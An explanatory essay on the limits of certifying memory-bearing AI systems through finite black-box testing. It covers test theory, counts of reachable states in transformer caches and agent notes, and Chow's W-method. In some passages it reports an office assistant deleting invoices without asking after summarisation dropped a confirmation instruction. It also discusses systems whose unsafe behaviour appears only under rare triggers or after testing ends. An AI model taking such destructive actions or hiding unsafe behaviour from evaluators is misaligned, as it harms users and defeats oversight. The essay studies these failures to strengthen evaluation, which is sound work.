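# Can finite testing certify an AI system with a very large internal memory?

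## What it means to certify a system that remembers

To certify a product is to examine it and then vouch in writing that it meets some requirement. This is simple in principle when the product has no memory. An adding circuit, for example, always gives the same output for the same input, so an examiner can test each input once. But in many AI systems, the response to an input depends on the inputs that came before it. A recurrent network updates a set of internal numbers at every step and uses them at the next one. A language model produces its answer from the whole conversation so far. An agent, which is a language model that carries out tasks with software tools, may keep notes and files for months. An examiner can run only finitely many tests on such a system, while the sequences of inputs it may receive in use have no fixed limit.

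Two hypothetical systems illustrate the range of difficulty. One is a small controller, perhaps for a pump, with 10 internal states and 5 possible inputs. The other is a language-model office assistant that reads email, acts on requests and keeps a one-megabyte notes file.

### A turnstile

Computer scientists usually study memory with a model called a Mealy machine. It has a finite set of states, one of which is the starting state, and a rule that gives an output and a next state for every combination of state and input. Vaandrager and Melse (2025), in *New Fault Domains for Conformance Testing of Finite State Machines*, illustrate it with a turnstile that accepts two inputs, a coin and a push on the bar:

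| State | Input | Output | Next state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Locked | Coin | No response | Unlocked |
| Locked | Push | Bar stays locked | Locked |
| Unlocked | Coin | No response | Unlocked |
| Unlocked | Push | Bar turns freely | Locked |

The state of a system is everything it carries from one step to the next that can affect its later outputs. The turnstile's state is a single bit. A system's history is the sequence of inputs since its last reset, which returns it to a known starting state. Many histories can lead to the same state. The turnstile is unlocked after one coin, after three coins, or after a push and then a coin, and nothing it does later depends on which of these happened. It has infinitely many possible histories but only two states, so we can hope to test it thoroughly.

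A reachable state is one that some possible history leads to. Suppose the engineer gave the turnstile two bits of memory but used only one. The memory can hold four patterns, but if no sequence of coins and pushes ever sets the spare bit, only two are reachable, and a fault that appears only when the spare bit is set will never occur in use. An examiner who knows only the size of the memory has to allow for all four patterns.

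In a black-box test, the examiner supplies inputs and observes outputs without access to the state or the code. Vaandrager and Melse define a test as a sequence of inputs that starts from the initial state, and a test suite as a finite set of such tests. The machine passes a test if its outputs match those of the specification. An examiner who resets the turnstile before each of a thousand pushes will find the bar locked every time, and will learn only how the turnstile responds to a push in its initial state. The examiner never sees the bar turn, because no test inserts a coin before the push.

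### One request after two histories

A user tells the office assistant to ask before deleting anything, and the assistant writes the instruction in its notes. When the user later asks it to clear out last year's invoices, it asks for confirmation first. Suppose instead that several busy weeks pass before the request, and in that time the assistant shortens its notes to save room and drops the line about deletions. The user makes the same request in the same words, and the assistant deletes the invoices without asking.

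*Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) describes how this failure can happen without an attacker. When a conversation outgrows the amount of text a model can read at once, it is automatically summarised, and this routine compaction may silently drop an instruction such as "confirm before acting". The paper points to real incidents in which agents then took destructive actions. A system will pass every time if the test starts with the instruction freshly written in its notes.

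In the invoice case, the assistant's behaviour changes while the correct behaviour stays the same. An unchanged answer can also stop being acceptable. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) deals with requests that look ordinary on their own but mean something different after earlier signs of distress or harmful intent. After OpenAI trained ChatGPT to consider those signs, safe responses in its internal tests of long conversations improved by 50% in suicide and self-harm cases and by 16% in cases of harm to others. OpenAI built those tests to be difficult, so the figures do not describe everyday use, but tests of single messages could not have measured the change.

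The same work also shows why resetting a system is harder than it sounds. OpenAI's system writes short safety summaries of some earlier conversations and can draw on them in later ones, so an examiner who opens a new conversation with such a system may still start from a state left by an earlier test. Resetting an agent is harder still, because its state may be spread over conversation history, databases, files and vector stores (collections of text that the agent searches by similarity of meaning), and a true reset has to restore them all. Switching the memory off for the tests does not solve the problem either. In *Remembering More, Risking More* (2026), an agent without memory committed fewer safety violations than agents with memory on the same streams of email, so testing only the agent without memory would have made the others look safer than they were.

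### Four claims a certificate might make

A certificate is a stated claim about behaviour, together with the evidence and assumptions behind it. "We tested it and it is safe" could mean at least four things, each requiring quite different evidence.

The most demanding claim is equivalence: for every sequence of inputs, the system gives exactly the outputs its specification requires. A single wrong output refuts this, provided the examiner has the specification right. To establish it, the examiner needs either a proof that compares the system's internal states and transitions with those of the specification, or a set of tests plus an assumption that makes those tests sufficient. Equivalence is a reasonable requirement for a pump controller or a network protocol. It means little for an office assistant, because nobody has a complete specification of how one should answer every email.

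A safety claim is weaker than a claim of equivalence. It states only that some unsafe output never occurs, for example that the bar never turns freely unless someone has put in a coin since the last person passed. A turnstile that wrongly beeps at every coin is not equivalent to its specification but can still satisfy this claim. A single history that ends in the unsafe output refutes the claim. To establish it, the examiner must show that no reachable state produces that output for any input, which here too requires either looking inside or adding an assumption to the tests. *Complete Requirements-based Testing with Finite State Machines* (2021) presents two ways of testing single requirements, and the guarantees of both depend on an assumed maximum number of states in the implementation. The weaker claim does not always take fewer tests. One of the two methods frequently needed far fewer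 tests than a check of full equivalence on a real application, but the other usually needs more.

A bounded claim is that no unsafe output occurs in the first T steps after a reset. A history of at most T inputs can refute it, and exhaustive testing can establish it, which is not true of the safety claim. If the system is deterministic, the set of possible inputs is finite and the reset works, the examiner can run every sequence of length T. Shorter sequences need no separate tests, because each is the beginning of a longer one. Ten steps of the turnstile require 1,024 tests. Ten steps of the controller with 5 inputs require 9,765,625, which a fast test rig could run. Twenty steps of the same controller require about 95 trillion tests, or three years at a million a second, and a proof over T steps is the better tool at that length. For the office assistant, exhaustive testing is infeasible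 even for one step, since a single input may be any email that anyone could write.

The length T has to reflect real use, because a certificate for twenty steps does not cover an assistant that a user leaves running for two thousand. During limited internal use of a model for long-running tasks, OpenAI found that its models were worse at remembering instructions on long runs. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) recommends evaluations that match the length of runs in deployment.

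The last claim, the rate claim, is that failures are rarer than a stated rate under a stated pattern of use. An examiner can refute it only by finding more failures than that rate could plausibly produce in histories sampled from the stated use, so a single failure is not enough. A large sample with few or no failures supports the claim to a stated degree of confidence. Most of the difficulty is in making the tests represent the stated use. *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation* (2026 preprint) studies models whose unsafe behaviour depends on a triggering context that is rare in tests and more common in deployment. When the examiner can expect few or no tests to include that context, black-box results leave the true risk undetermined, even if the examiner chooses each query based on earlier answers. For a system with memory, the context includes everything that months of use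 may have added to its notes.

Language models often add randomness to their answers, which complicates all four claims. A system that passes a test once may fail it on a second attempt from the same state. The examiner can fix the random numbers, treat them as one more input, or settle for a claim about probabilities. The argument that follows leaves out randomness because it already holds for fully deterministic machines.

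### The argument from the longest test

Without some assumption about the system, no finite black-box test suite can establish equivalence or rule out unsafe outputs. Vaandrager and Melse explain why in a few lines.

For any finite test suite, there is a faulty machine that passes every test. If the longest test has N inputs, this machine can be built from a copy of a correct machine and a counter that starts at zero on every reset and goes up by one with each input. It gives the copy's outputs for the first N inputs and a different output at input N + 1. Every test starts from a reset and contains at most N inputs, so the faulty machine and the correct one produce the same outputs throughout the suite. The faulty machine is still not equivalent to the specification, and if its output at input N + 1 is unsafe, the safety claim is false as well. An examiner who relies only on the test record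 must certify both machines or reject both, because their records are identical.

Vaandrager and Melse discuss a suite of five tests for the turnstile, the longest of which has five inputs: push, coin, push, coin, push. In this case, the construction gives a turnstile that behaves properly for five inputs after each reset and then lets everyone through free. It passes all five tests and needs four bits of memory, one for the lock and three to count to five. The suite also misses a faulty turnstile from the paper that has only five states and goes wrong on coin, push, coin, push, which is shorter than the longest test. So a finite suite can miss even faults that appear within N inputs. An examiner with enough time could catch those by running every sequence up to that length, but would still miss faults that appear only later.

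Cleverer testing does not solve this problem. If the examiner makes the tests longer, N, the length of the longest test, grows, and the argument applies again to the new N. If the examiner picks each input after seeing the previous output, the two machines still give the same outputs, so the examiner makes the same choices with both and stops at the same point. Random inputs fail for the same reason. If the examiner skips the resets and runs one enormous session, that session becomes the longest test. If the counter survives resets, as it might in an assistant's notes file, the faulty machine has to count all the inputs in the whole test campaign, which is a larger but still finite number.

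The argument shows that a system with a perfect test record can still fail later, but not how likely such a failure is, which is a matter for a rate claim. Even if engineers do not deliberately build machines that fail only after testing ends, late failures can happen without malice or much complexity. In 2015 the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) issued an urgent directive for all Boeing 787 aircraft (Federal Register, 2015). A software counter in the units that control the electrical generators would overflow after 248 days of continuous power and put its unit into a failsafe mode. If the four main units had started at the same time, all four would shut down together, and the aircraft would lose all its alternating current, whatever the phase of flight. The directive does not give the size of the counter, but 2^31 hundredths of a second is about 248.6 days, which suggests a 32-bit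 number that counted time in hundredths of a second.

Boeing found this fault in laboratory testing, but only after the aircraft had entered service. Month-long test sessions, with the power turned off between them, could have continued for decades without revealing it.

### How little memory a delay takes

A counter of b bits has 2^b values, so a system can use it to delay a change in behaviour for about 2^b steps. Each extra bit doubles the delay. With 10 bits the delay is about a thousand steps, and with 32 bits it is about 4.3 billion. A 64-bit counter that increases a billion times a second takes about 585 years to go through all its values.

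A 64-bit counter would outlast any conceivable test programme, yet it would take up only eight bytes of the office assistant's million-byte notes file. Anything that builds up slowly with use can act as such a counter, even if nobody intended it to. Examples are a log that eventually fills the file, or notes that eventually grow long enough for the assistant to summarise them.

If the small controller really has only 10 states, it can count only to about ten, so it cannot behave correctly for a thousand steps and then change for the first time. Any departure from its specification must show up on some fairly short sequence of inputs, and a finite test suite can include all of those sequences. The argument from the longest test fails here because the examiner knows, from a source other than the tests, how many states the controller has.

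Researchers on testing define a fault domain as the set of possible systems that the tester assumes includes the real one. They call a test suite complete when every wrong system in that set fails at least one of its tests. *Effective grey-box testing with partial FSM models* (2021) states that without such additional hypotheses, no suite can guarantee to reveal every violation in every implementation. Recent work, such as *Complete Test Suites for Effectful Automata* (2026), extends the theory to more kinds of machine but keeps this condition. *Intrinsic Properties of Complete Test Suites* (2015) uses the sizes of a suite and the specification to compute a number of states beyond which the suite cannot be complete.

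An examiner learns more by asking which assumption would make a finite set of tests sufficient, and whether anyone can check it, than by asking how many tests are enough. A limit on the number of states makes finite testing sufficient, but Vaandrager and Melse doubt that a black-box tester usually has any sensible way to set a small one, since each additional true-or-false variable in the program may double the number of extra states. The FAA's interim remedy for the 787 relied on an assumption that was much easier to check. Until the FAA's *Airworthiness Directives; The Boeing Company Airplanes* made new software compulsory in 2018, airlines had to switch off the electrical power at least every 120 days, at an estimated cost of $85 each time. Each power-down reset the counter, so its behaviour on day 248 no longer mattered, and an inspector could confirm from the maintenance log that no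 aircraft had gone more than 120 days without one. The office assistant has no such log, and the examiner has to begin by finding out how much it can remember.

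## Measuring how much internal state a system has

To measure a system's internal state, an examiner first lists every place the system stores it. The list excludes a neural network's weights, the numbers produced by training, unless they change during use.

### An inventory

| Where the state is | Who can read it | How to copy it | How to reset it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden vectors of a recurrent network | Whoever runs the model | Save the numbers, or replay the whole history | Put back the starting values |
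| Attention cache of a transformer | Whoever runs the model; customers of a hosted service see only the text | Save the cache, or save the text and recompute | Start again with an empty context |
| Notes that an agent searches | The agent's operator | Export the entries with their index and timestamps | Load an earlier export |
| Files that an agent writes | Anyone with access to the disk | Copy the files | Restore the copy |
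| Outside systems that an agent changes, such as mailboxes | The owner of each system, often another company | Often possible only with a simulated version | Often impossible, since nobody can unsend an email |

The same information may be stored in several of these places. For example, when an agent retrieves a note, the text enters the conversation, and deleting the note does not delete that copy.

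The state of an agent's notes also includes more than their text. *Governing Evolving Memory in LLM Agents* (Lam, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes agents that choose when to add, update, delete or retrieve a memory. In the design it proposes, each entry loses weight with the time since its last successful retrieval, and the system deletes or archives entries that fall below a threshold. A search today can therefore affect what the agent finds next month, and the agent's behaviour can change just because time passes. To copy the state of such notes, an examiner would need to copy the retrieval times as well as the text.

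The examiner must decide whether the outside systems an AI uses are part of the system being certified. If the office assistant's mailbox is part of the system, its contents are state. If it isn't, each email the assistant reads is an input and belongs to the history. Either choice works, but an examiner who makes neither and never puts emails in the mailbox during testing has evidence only of how the assistant behaves when its mailbox is empty.

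### The size of a cache and of a recurrent state

Language models read and write text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. In a transformer, the most common design, each layer combines information from the earlier tokens when it processes a new one. To avoid repeating old calculations, the software stores two lists of numbers for every token in every layer. One is the key, which determines how much weight the token gets, and the other is the value, which is what the token contributes. A layer usually has several pairs of these, one for each "key-value head". The size of this attention cache is:

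**bits = 2 × layers × key-value heads × head dimension × bits per number × tokens**

The factor of 2 accounts for each head storing both a key and a value. Each of these is a list of numbers whose length is the head dimension.

*Ministral 3* (2026) describes a family of open models from Mistral, the largest of which has 14 billion parameters, 40 layers, 8 key-value heads and a context of up to 262,144 tokens. aimeri's *Ministral 3 14B Base 2512 text*, a text-only copy on Hugging Face, lists a head dimension of 128. With 16-bit numbers, each token adds 2 × 40 × 8 × 128 × 16 = 1,310,720 bits, or about 164 kilobytes, to the key-value cache. A full context takes about 344 billion bits, or 43 gigabytes.

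The number of parameters is a poor guide to this figure. *The Residual Stream Is All You Need* (Qasim, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports the same calculation for Gemma 3-4B, which has less than a third as many parameters, and the result is about 139 kilobytes per token. The formula can also overstate the cache's size. In 29 of that model's 34 layers, attention covers only a window of recent tokens, so the software can discard older entries.

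A recurrent model's state stays the same size however long the text gets. A current example is RWKV-7, described in *RWKV-7 "Goose" with Expressive Dynamic State Evolution* (Peng, Zhang and colleagues, 2025). The 2.9-billion-parameter version keeps 40 grids of 64 × 64 numbers in each of its 32 layers, or 5,242,880 numbers in total. Another 163,840 numbers carry over information from the previous token. At 16 bits each, the whole state takes up 86.5 million bits, or 10.8 megabytes. The Ministral cache reaches that size after 66 tokens, about the length of a short paragraph.

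### Stored bits and reachable states

The full Ministral cache could hold any of 2 to the power of 344 billion bit patterns. Almost none of these patterns can occur, because the software computes the cache from the tokens. If the weights are fixed and the computation is deterministic, the same tokens always produce the same cache. So a sequence of T tokens from a vocabulary of V tokens can produce at most V^T different caches.

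A context of 131,072 tokens is half of Ministral's maximum. Assume a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, which is close to the size of Ministral's and to that of Llama 3, which *TokEval* (2026) puts at 128,256. Each token then takes log₂ 128,000 ≈ 16.97 bits to specify, and the full context takes about 2.2 million bits. Including shorter conversations adds almost nothing to this total. Ministral's cache for 131,072 tokens occupies 172 billion bits, about 77,000 times as many as the examiner needs to identify its contents.

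This count covers text only. Ministral 3 also accepts images, and an examiner who allows them has to add the number of possible images.

Qasim and colleagues tested whether the cache adds information to the text. They removed it from six models, recomputed everything from the text, and generated 30 tokens. When the software always picked the most probable token, the models produced the same output with and without the cache. The models had at most 4 billion parameters, but the argument depends on their architecture, not their size. An examiner can therefore save a conversation as 280 kilobytes of text instead of 21 gigabytes of cache. The two are exactly interchangeable only if the computer performs its arithmetic in the same order each time. A busy server may group requests differently from one moment to the next, which can change the order of additions and therefore the rounding, making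 the cache depend slightly on other customers' requests.

Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) show in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* that different conversations hardly ever lead to the same internal state, so the count V^T is not a gross exaggeration. They prove that, for almost every setting of the weights, two different texts give different internal states at the last token. In billions of comparisons on six models, they found no exception. Their proof treats the model's numbers as exact, but rounding can make two different states identical. In the 14-billion-parameter Ministral model, for example, the last token's vector has 5,120 numbers, or 81,920 bits at 16 bits each. Beyond about 4,800 tokens, there are more possible texts than possible vectors, so some texts must share a vector. The cache as a whole can hold far more distinct states than this one vector.

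Nikolaou and colleagues also give an algorithm that recovers the exact text from the internal states of a single layer, so anyone who obtains those states can recover the conversation.

A better reason to reduce the count is that most sequences of tokens are gibberish. *Memory as a Markov Matrix* (2026) therefore replaces the vocabulary size with the much smaller number of words that can sensibly follow each word. But even if only 100 tokens were plausible at each position, there would be about 2^871,000 possible conversations of 131,072 tokens. The office assistant's users can also paste in log files, passwords or a foreign alphabet, so a certificate that counts only sensible text needs a filter that rejects everything else.

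The table compares the three memories.

| Memory | Stored bits | Reachable states: at most 2 to the power of |
|---|---|---|
| Ministral 3 14B cache, 131,072 tokens | 172 billion | 2.2 million |
| RWKV-7 2.9B state, any number of tokens | 86.5 million | 86.5 million |
| Notes file of one megabyte | 8 million | 8 million |

The notes file is the smallest of the three, but it has far more possible contents than the 21-gigabyte cache. Even if the assistant writes only the 95 printable characters of basic English text, the exponent is 6.6 million. Many of these contents may be reachable, because users can dictate what the assistant writes. The file also survives when a conversation ends, while the cache does not. An examiner who focuses on the model's long context and treats the notes as secondary would overlook the larger set of possible states.

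The RWKV-7 figure is so high because the model has no limit on the length of its history. Its vocabulary has 65,536 tokens, or 16 bits per token, so for the first 5.4 million tokens the number of possible texts limits how many states the model can reach. After that, only the size of the memory limits it. The true number of reachable states may be much smaller, but nobody can calculate it from the configuration.

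The context limit restricts the number of possible internal states of a transformer, provided the software makes the state depend only on the tokens in the window. *Large Language Models as Markov Chains* (Zekri, Odonnat et al., 2024) assumes that a model with a full window drops its oldest token and works only from the rest. If the software instead deletes the oldest cache entries and keeps the others unchanged, the remaining entries may still depend on the deleted text, because the model computed them while that text was present. In that case, the tokens left in the window no longer determine the state.

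### States that behave alike

Some reachable states differ in ways that never affect the system's behavior. Suppose the turnstile's spare bit flips each time someone inserts a coin, but nothing else in the machine uses it. The machine can now reach all four patterns of the two bits. The bar still behaves as it did before, so a tester has only two states to tell apart, locked and unlocked.

Vaandrager and Melse define two states as equivalent if every possible sequence of inputs produces the same outputs from both, and a machine as minimal if no two of its states are equivalent. Histories can be grouped in the same way, with two histories in one group if no later sequence of inputs could reveal which of them took place. By the Myhill-Nerode theorem, from the 1950s, the number of such groups equals the number of states in the smallest machine with that behaviour.

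For the small controller, an engineer with the full table of states and transitions can find this number by minimisation. The engineer first groups states that give the same output for each of the 5 inputs, then splits any group in which the same input takes two states to different groups, and repeats this until no group splits. With 10 states, this takes at most nine rounds, counting the first grouping, so any two states that are not equivalent can be separated by a sequence of at most nine inputs. Methods for building complete test suites depend on such short separating sequences.

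No one can write out a full table of the transitions between states for a large language model. Zekri and colleagues did it for a toy model with a vocabulary of two tokens and a context window of three, which has 2 + 4 + 8 = 14 states. For GPT-3, released in 2020, they estimated about 10^9632 possible transitions.

The office assistant has many states even if the examiner counts only differences that affect the certified behaviour, because the definition covers every possible future input. Suppose the certificate concerns only whether the assistant asks before it deletes something, and one version of its notes mentions a dental appointment while another doesn't. A user could write, "If my notes mention a dentist, delete the old invoices without asking." If the assistant obeys, it asks before deleting with one version of the notes but not with the other, so the two versions count as different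 states. A user can turn almost any difference in the notes into a difference in deletions this way. The ability to follow arbitrary instructions, which makes the assistant useful, therefore also keeps its states from merging. To reduce the count, an engineer would have to stop most of the notes from influencing deletions.

### What tests reveal about the number of states

An examiner can prove that a deterministic system has at least a certain number of states without access to its code. For example, the turnstile's bar stays locked if the examiner pushes it right after a reset, but turns if the examiner inserts a coin between the reset and the push. The two histories must have led to different states, so the turnstile has at least two. In general, a system has at least k states if the examiner can find k histories such that, for every pair, some later sequence of inputs produces different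 outputs after one history than after the other.

To test the office assistant, the examiner restores the same snapshot 1,000 times, each time giving the assistant a different door code and then asking for the code. If it answers correctly every time, it has at least 1,000 states.

Tests can prove only a small fraction of the memory such a system has. Vaandrager and Melse represent a set of test results as a tree that starts at the reset and branches wherever two tests first differ. Each point in the tree is one history that the examiner has tried. A machine with one state for each point would reproduce all the results, so the tests can never prove more states than there are points. A million tests of a thousand inputs each give at most about a billion points, or 2^30. They could therefore prove at most about 30 bits of memory, in a system whose notes file alone holds 8 million bits. If the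 assistant recalls a thousand random door codes, the examiner may reasonably extrapolate that it would recall the others, but the tests don't prove it.

Tests cannot prove an upper limit on the number of states, because they cannot exclude a faulty machine that counts its inputs and changes its behaviour only after the longest test. If the change comes after m inputs, the machine has more than m states, since each value of the counter is a different number of steps from the change. Because m can be arbitrarily large, so can the number of states consistent with the test results.

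Current architectures can count this way. Peng and colleagues prove that for any number n, there is a two-layer RWKV-7 model that outputs the current position in the text modulo 2n. They construct the weights by hand, so the proof does not show that ordinary training would produce a counter. But to rule one out, an examiner has to inspect the weights or the design, or limit the length of use.

An upper limit must therefore come from outside the tests. The number of memory cells in the hardware, the length of the context window and the maximum size of the notes file can each provide one. For the controller, 4 bits of memory would give a limit of 16 states, close enough to 10 to be useful. The limits for the assistant are correct but far too large to be useful.

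### When the outputs are random

Language models usually sample each token from a probability distribution, so two states are equivalent only if they give every possible output the same probability under every sequence of future inputs. This is stricter than requiring the same most probable answer. For example, one version of the assistant's notes might lead it to ask for confirmation 99% of the time, and another 97%. The difference may disappear if the software always picks the most probable token, but with sampling the two versions are different states, and the difference may matter to a user with many invoices.

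Randomness can also add reachable states. The 131,072 tokens of a conversation include the model's replies. In a deterministic system, the user's inputs determine those replies, so if the replies make up half the text, specifying the state takes about 1.1 million bits instead of 2.2 million. When the software samples its replies at random, the same inputs can lead to many different replies, and each becomes part of the state for the next step.

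The amount of randomness, which engineers control with a setting called temperature, also affects how long an earlier state matters. In Zekri and colleagues' toy model, the influence of the starting text wore off after about 30 steps at a temperature of 2 and about 300 steps at a temperature of 1. At a temperature of 0.2, it was still present after a million steps, even though the window covered only three tokens.

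Randomness also weakens the examiner's tests. A single difference in outputs proves that two states differ only if the system is deterministic, because a random system can give different answers from the same state. To distinguish a state that gives a particular answer 99% of the time from one that gives it 97% of the time, the examiner needs roughly 770 runs from each state for an 80% chance of detecting the difference and a 5% risk of a false alarm. The lower limit on the number of states is therefore a statistical claim and needs a confidence level.

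The examiner can recover most of what was lost to randomness by fixing the random seed. Computers usually produce random numbers with a deterministic formula that starts from a number called the seed. The generator updates its own memory at each draw, so that memory counts as state and belongs in the inventory. If the examiner can set the seed and the arithmetic runs in a fixed order, the assistant is deterministic again. The examiner can then repeat a failure exactly, or change one line of the notes and see the effect under the same random draws.

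Many commercial services do not let customers set the random seed, so the examiner cannot replay a failure. If the assistant deletes invoices without asking in one run out of a thousand, the cause may be a rare random draw or a log in its files that reached some length for the first time. Restoring the same snapshot before every run helps to separate these explanations, because it keeps the log from growing from one run to the next.

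## Complete test suites when the number of states is bounded

When an examiner has a trustworthy upper limit on the number of states in the system, a method from the 1970s produces a complete test suite. A person can apply the method on paper for a small machine. The number of tests depends mostly on how far the limit exceeds the number of states in the specification.

### From thought experiments to a method

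In "Gedanken-experiments on Sequential Machines" (1956), the mathematician Edward F. Moore described thought experiments in which an experimenter has to work out what is inside a machine from black-box tests alone. Lee and Yannakakis, in *Conformance Testing*, credit this paper with the basic framework for testing such machines. Moore asked how to tell whether a machine matches a given description, proposed an approach and asked for a better one. According to Vaandrager and Melse, he was not aiming for a practical method. He knew how quickly the number of tests can grow, and introduced the example of a combination lock in the same paper to show it.

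Hennie found a partial answer in 1964. Some machines have an input sequence that produces a different response from each state, and Hennie's test is short when that sequence is short. For machines without such a sequence, his tests could be exponentially long. Test length also grew exponentially with the number of states that a fault might add, and Hennie wrote that allowing for many such states would not be practical without further work.

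Vasilevskii (Soviet Union, 1973) and Chow (Bell Laboratories, 1978) independently showed that, for a fixed number of added states, the test suite needs to grow only polynomially with the size of the specification. Lee and Yannakakis report that Vasilevskii proved his upper bound by showing that short enough tests exist, without giving an efficient algorithm for constructing them. Chow gave a procedure that an engineer could follow.

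Chow (1978), in *Testing Software Design Modeled by Finite-State Machines*, wanted to check designs before anyone had written a working program. He knew the design but had only a prose description of what it should do, so the unknown machine was the correct one. Someone therefore had to estimate its maximum number of states, which Chow says takes human judgment. Testers now usually apply his method in reverse, with a known specification and an unknown implementation. The mathematics is the same because equivalence between machines is symmetric.

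The specification has n states after minimisation, and the real system has at most m. The difference e = m − n is the number of extra states. Testers call a suite m-complete if it is complete for machines with at most m states.

### The W-method

Testers call Chow's procedure the W-method. In the form that Kruger, Junges and Rot (2024) give in *Small Test Suites for Active Automata Learning*, every test starts from a reset and joins three sequences of inputs:

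1. An access sequence takes the specified machine from its starting state to one of its states. The examiner chooses one for each state, and the one for the starting state is empty.
2. The middle part is any sequence of at most e + 1 inputs, including the empty sequence.
3. A separating sequence comes from a set called W. For any two specified states, at least one sequence in W produces different outputs.

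The suite contains every combination of the three. If the system has k inputs and W contains w sequences, the size of the suite is:

**number of tests ≤ n × (1 + k + k² + … + k^(e+1)) × w**

The suite includes separating sequences because a correct output does not prove that the system moved to the correct next state. For example, the test "push, coin, coin, push" exercises all four transitions in the turnstile's specification, and the bar should turn only on the last push. A faulty turnstile can pass this test even if it never locks again after the first coin. Chow calls such a fault a transfer error, and gives examples that escape both a suite that exercises every transition and one that exercises every pair of consecutive transitions. To catch a transfer error, the examiner has to apply more inputs after the transition and check which state the system reached.

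### The turnstile by hand

The turnstile has two states, so it needs two access sequences. The empty sequence reaches the locked state, and a single coin reaches the unlocked state. A single push is the only separating sequence needed.

If a fault cannot add states, e is 0 and the middle part is empty, a coin or a push. That gives 2 × 3 × 1 = 6 tests. One of them, coin then push, appears twice, and two are the beginnings of longer tests. Three tests remain:

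| Test | Correct outputs |
|---|---|
| Push, push | Stays locked, stays locked |
| Coin, coin, push | No response, no response, turns freely |
| Coin, push, push | No response, turns freely, stays locked |

Suppose a turnstile with at most two states passes all three tests. A push after a reset and a push after one coin give different results, so the machine has exactly two states, and the examiner can tell from a single push which one it was in. In the test push, push, the bar is still locked at the second push, so a push in the locked state leaves the machine locked. In coin, coin, push, the bar turns on the push, so a second coin leaves the machine unlocked. In coin, push, push, the bar is locked at the last push, so the machine locked itself after letting someone through. Together with the first coin, which unlocks the bar, these results fill in every row of the specification's table.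 The machine must therefore be the specified turnstile, and the examiner has learned from eight inputs how it will respond to histories of any length.

The conclusion depends on the limit of two states. A faulty turnstile with three states could store a second coin and then let two people through. It would pass all three tests, because none of them includes inserting two coins and then pushing twice.

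To allow for one extra state, the examiner extends the middle part to two inputs. The formula now gives 2 × 7 × 1 = 14 tests, of which 11 are different and six remain after the examiner drops those that begin longer ones:

- Push, coin, push
- Push, push, push
- Coin, coin, coin, push
- Coin, coin, push, push
- Coin, push, coin, push
- Coin, push, push, push

The fourth test catches the turnstile that counts coins. The fifth happens to catch Vaandrager and Melse's faulty five-state turnstile, although the theorem covers only machines with up to three states.

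### Why no fault within the limit escapes

Kruger and colleagues split the argument for larger machines into two lemmas. The first shows that the tests reach every state of the real system, including states that are not in the specification.

If the system passes the tests that consist of an access sequence followed directly by a separating sequence, the n access sequences must lead to n different states of the real system. At most e other states exist. If one starts with these n states and repeatedly adds every state that one more input can reach, each round must add at least one new state until none are left. Every state of the real system is therefore at most e inputs away from the end of some access sequence.

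The middle part is one input longer than this, so the tests also apply every input in every state of the real system. Each time, they check the next state with all the separating sequences. The examiner does not know which tests led to the same real state, but does not need to. If the system passes, each of its states produces the same outputs for the separating sequences as a specified state. No two specified states produce the same outputs for all the sequences, so each real state has exactly one counterpart in the specification.

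For every state of the real system and every input, the tests have shown that the output is correct and that the next state matches the correct state of the specification. Since the system and the specification start in matching states and every input takes them to matching states, their outputs never differ, however long the input sequence.

### From 540 tests to 5.5 billion

The small controller has 10 specified states and 5 inputs. Lee and Yannakakis state that a minimal machine with n states never needs more than n − 1 separating sequences, so 9 are enough for the controller. If a fault cannot add states, the middle part of each test is either empty or a single input, which gives 6 possibilities. The suite then has at most 10 × 6 × 9 = 540 tests.

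Suppose the program contains one true-or-false variable that the specification does not mention. This can double the number of states to 20, so e is 10 and the middle part can have up to 11 inputs. The number of possible middle parts is 1 + 5 + 25 + … + 5^11 = (5^12 − 1) / 4 = 61,035,156. The suite has at most 10 × 61,035,156 × 9 = 5,493,164,040 tests, or about 5.5 billion.

How long these tests take depends on the test equipment. Smetsers, Moerman and colleagues (2016) report in *Complementing Model Learning with Mutation-Based Fuzzing* that their software could run about 10,000 tests a second on one processor core. With a controller connected to a real pump, the rate might be one test a second.

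| Limit on states | Extra states | Tests, at most | At 10,000 a second | At one a second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 540 | 0.05 seconds | 9 minutes |
| 16 | 6 | 8.8 million | 15 minutes | 102 days |
| 20 | 10 | 5.5 billion | 6 days | 174 years |
| 40 | 30 | 5.2 × 10^23 | 1.7 trillion years | 17 quadrillion years |

The limit of 16 states corresponds to a controller with 4 bits of memory. A complete test of simulated hardware is still possible with one unknown variable, but with two it is infeasible on any equipment.

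The numbers of tests in the table are upper limits, because the formula counts some tests more than once. If the examiner builds access sequences by adding one input at a time to shorter ones, many combinations produce the same test. Removing the duplicates reduces 540 tests to at most 459, and 5.5 billion to at most 4.5 billion. Chow's example, a program that prints only the comments in a text, has 4 states, 3 inputs and 2 separating sequences. The formula gives 32 tests, and the procedure in his paper gives 26. In both examples the examiner can also drop tests that are the beginnings of longer ones.

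For the controller with a limit of 20 states, these savings still leave at least 400 million tests. Extending each of the 10 access sequences by each of the 5 inputs gives 50 sequences, 9 of which are access sequences themselves. Each of the other 41 can be followed by any of 5^10 sequences of ten inputs. None of the resulting 400 million sequences is the beginning of another, so each needs its own test.

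### The combination lock

An examiner might hope that a better method than Chow's would avoid the exponential growth. The combination lock shows that none can.

Suppose the specification describes a one-state keypad with k keys that responds "closed" to every key. A faulty keypad opens whenever the last L keys pressed match a secret sequence. It needs only L states, to record how many keys of the secret the most recent keypresses have matched. There are k^L possible secrets, each giving a different faulty keypad with L states, and a complete suite has to open every one of them.

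Each keypress completes only one sequence of length L, so it can open at most one of the k^L faulty keypads. The examiner therefore needs at least k^L keypresses to rule them all out. The specification has one state and each faulty keypad has L, so the number of extra states, e, is L − 1, and k^L equals k^(e+1). The middle part of the W-method also contains this factor.

Choosing each key after seeing the last response does not help, because every keypad responds the same way until it opens. Overlapping the codes helps a little. Trying every four-digit code separately on a ten-digit keypad takes 40,000 keypresses, but a de Bruijn sequence, which overlaps the codes, takes only 10,003. That saves a factor of about four, the length of the code, but the number of keypresses still grows about tenfold with each extra digit.

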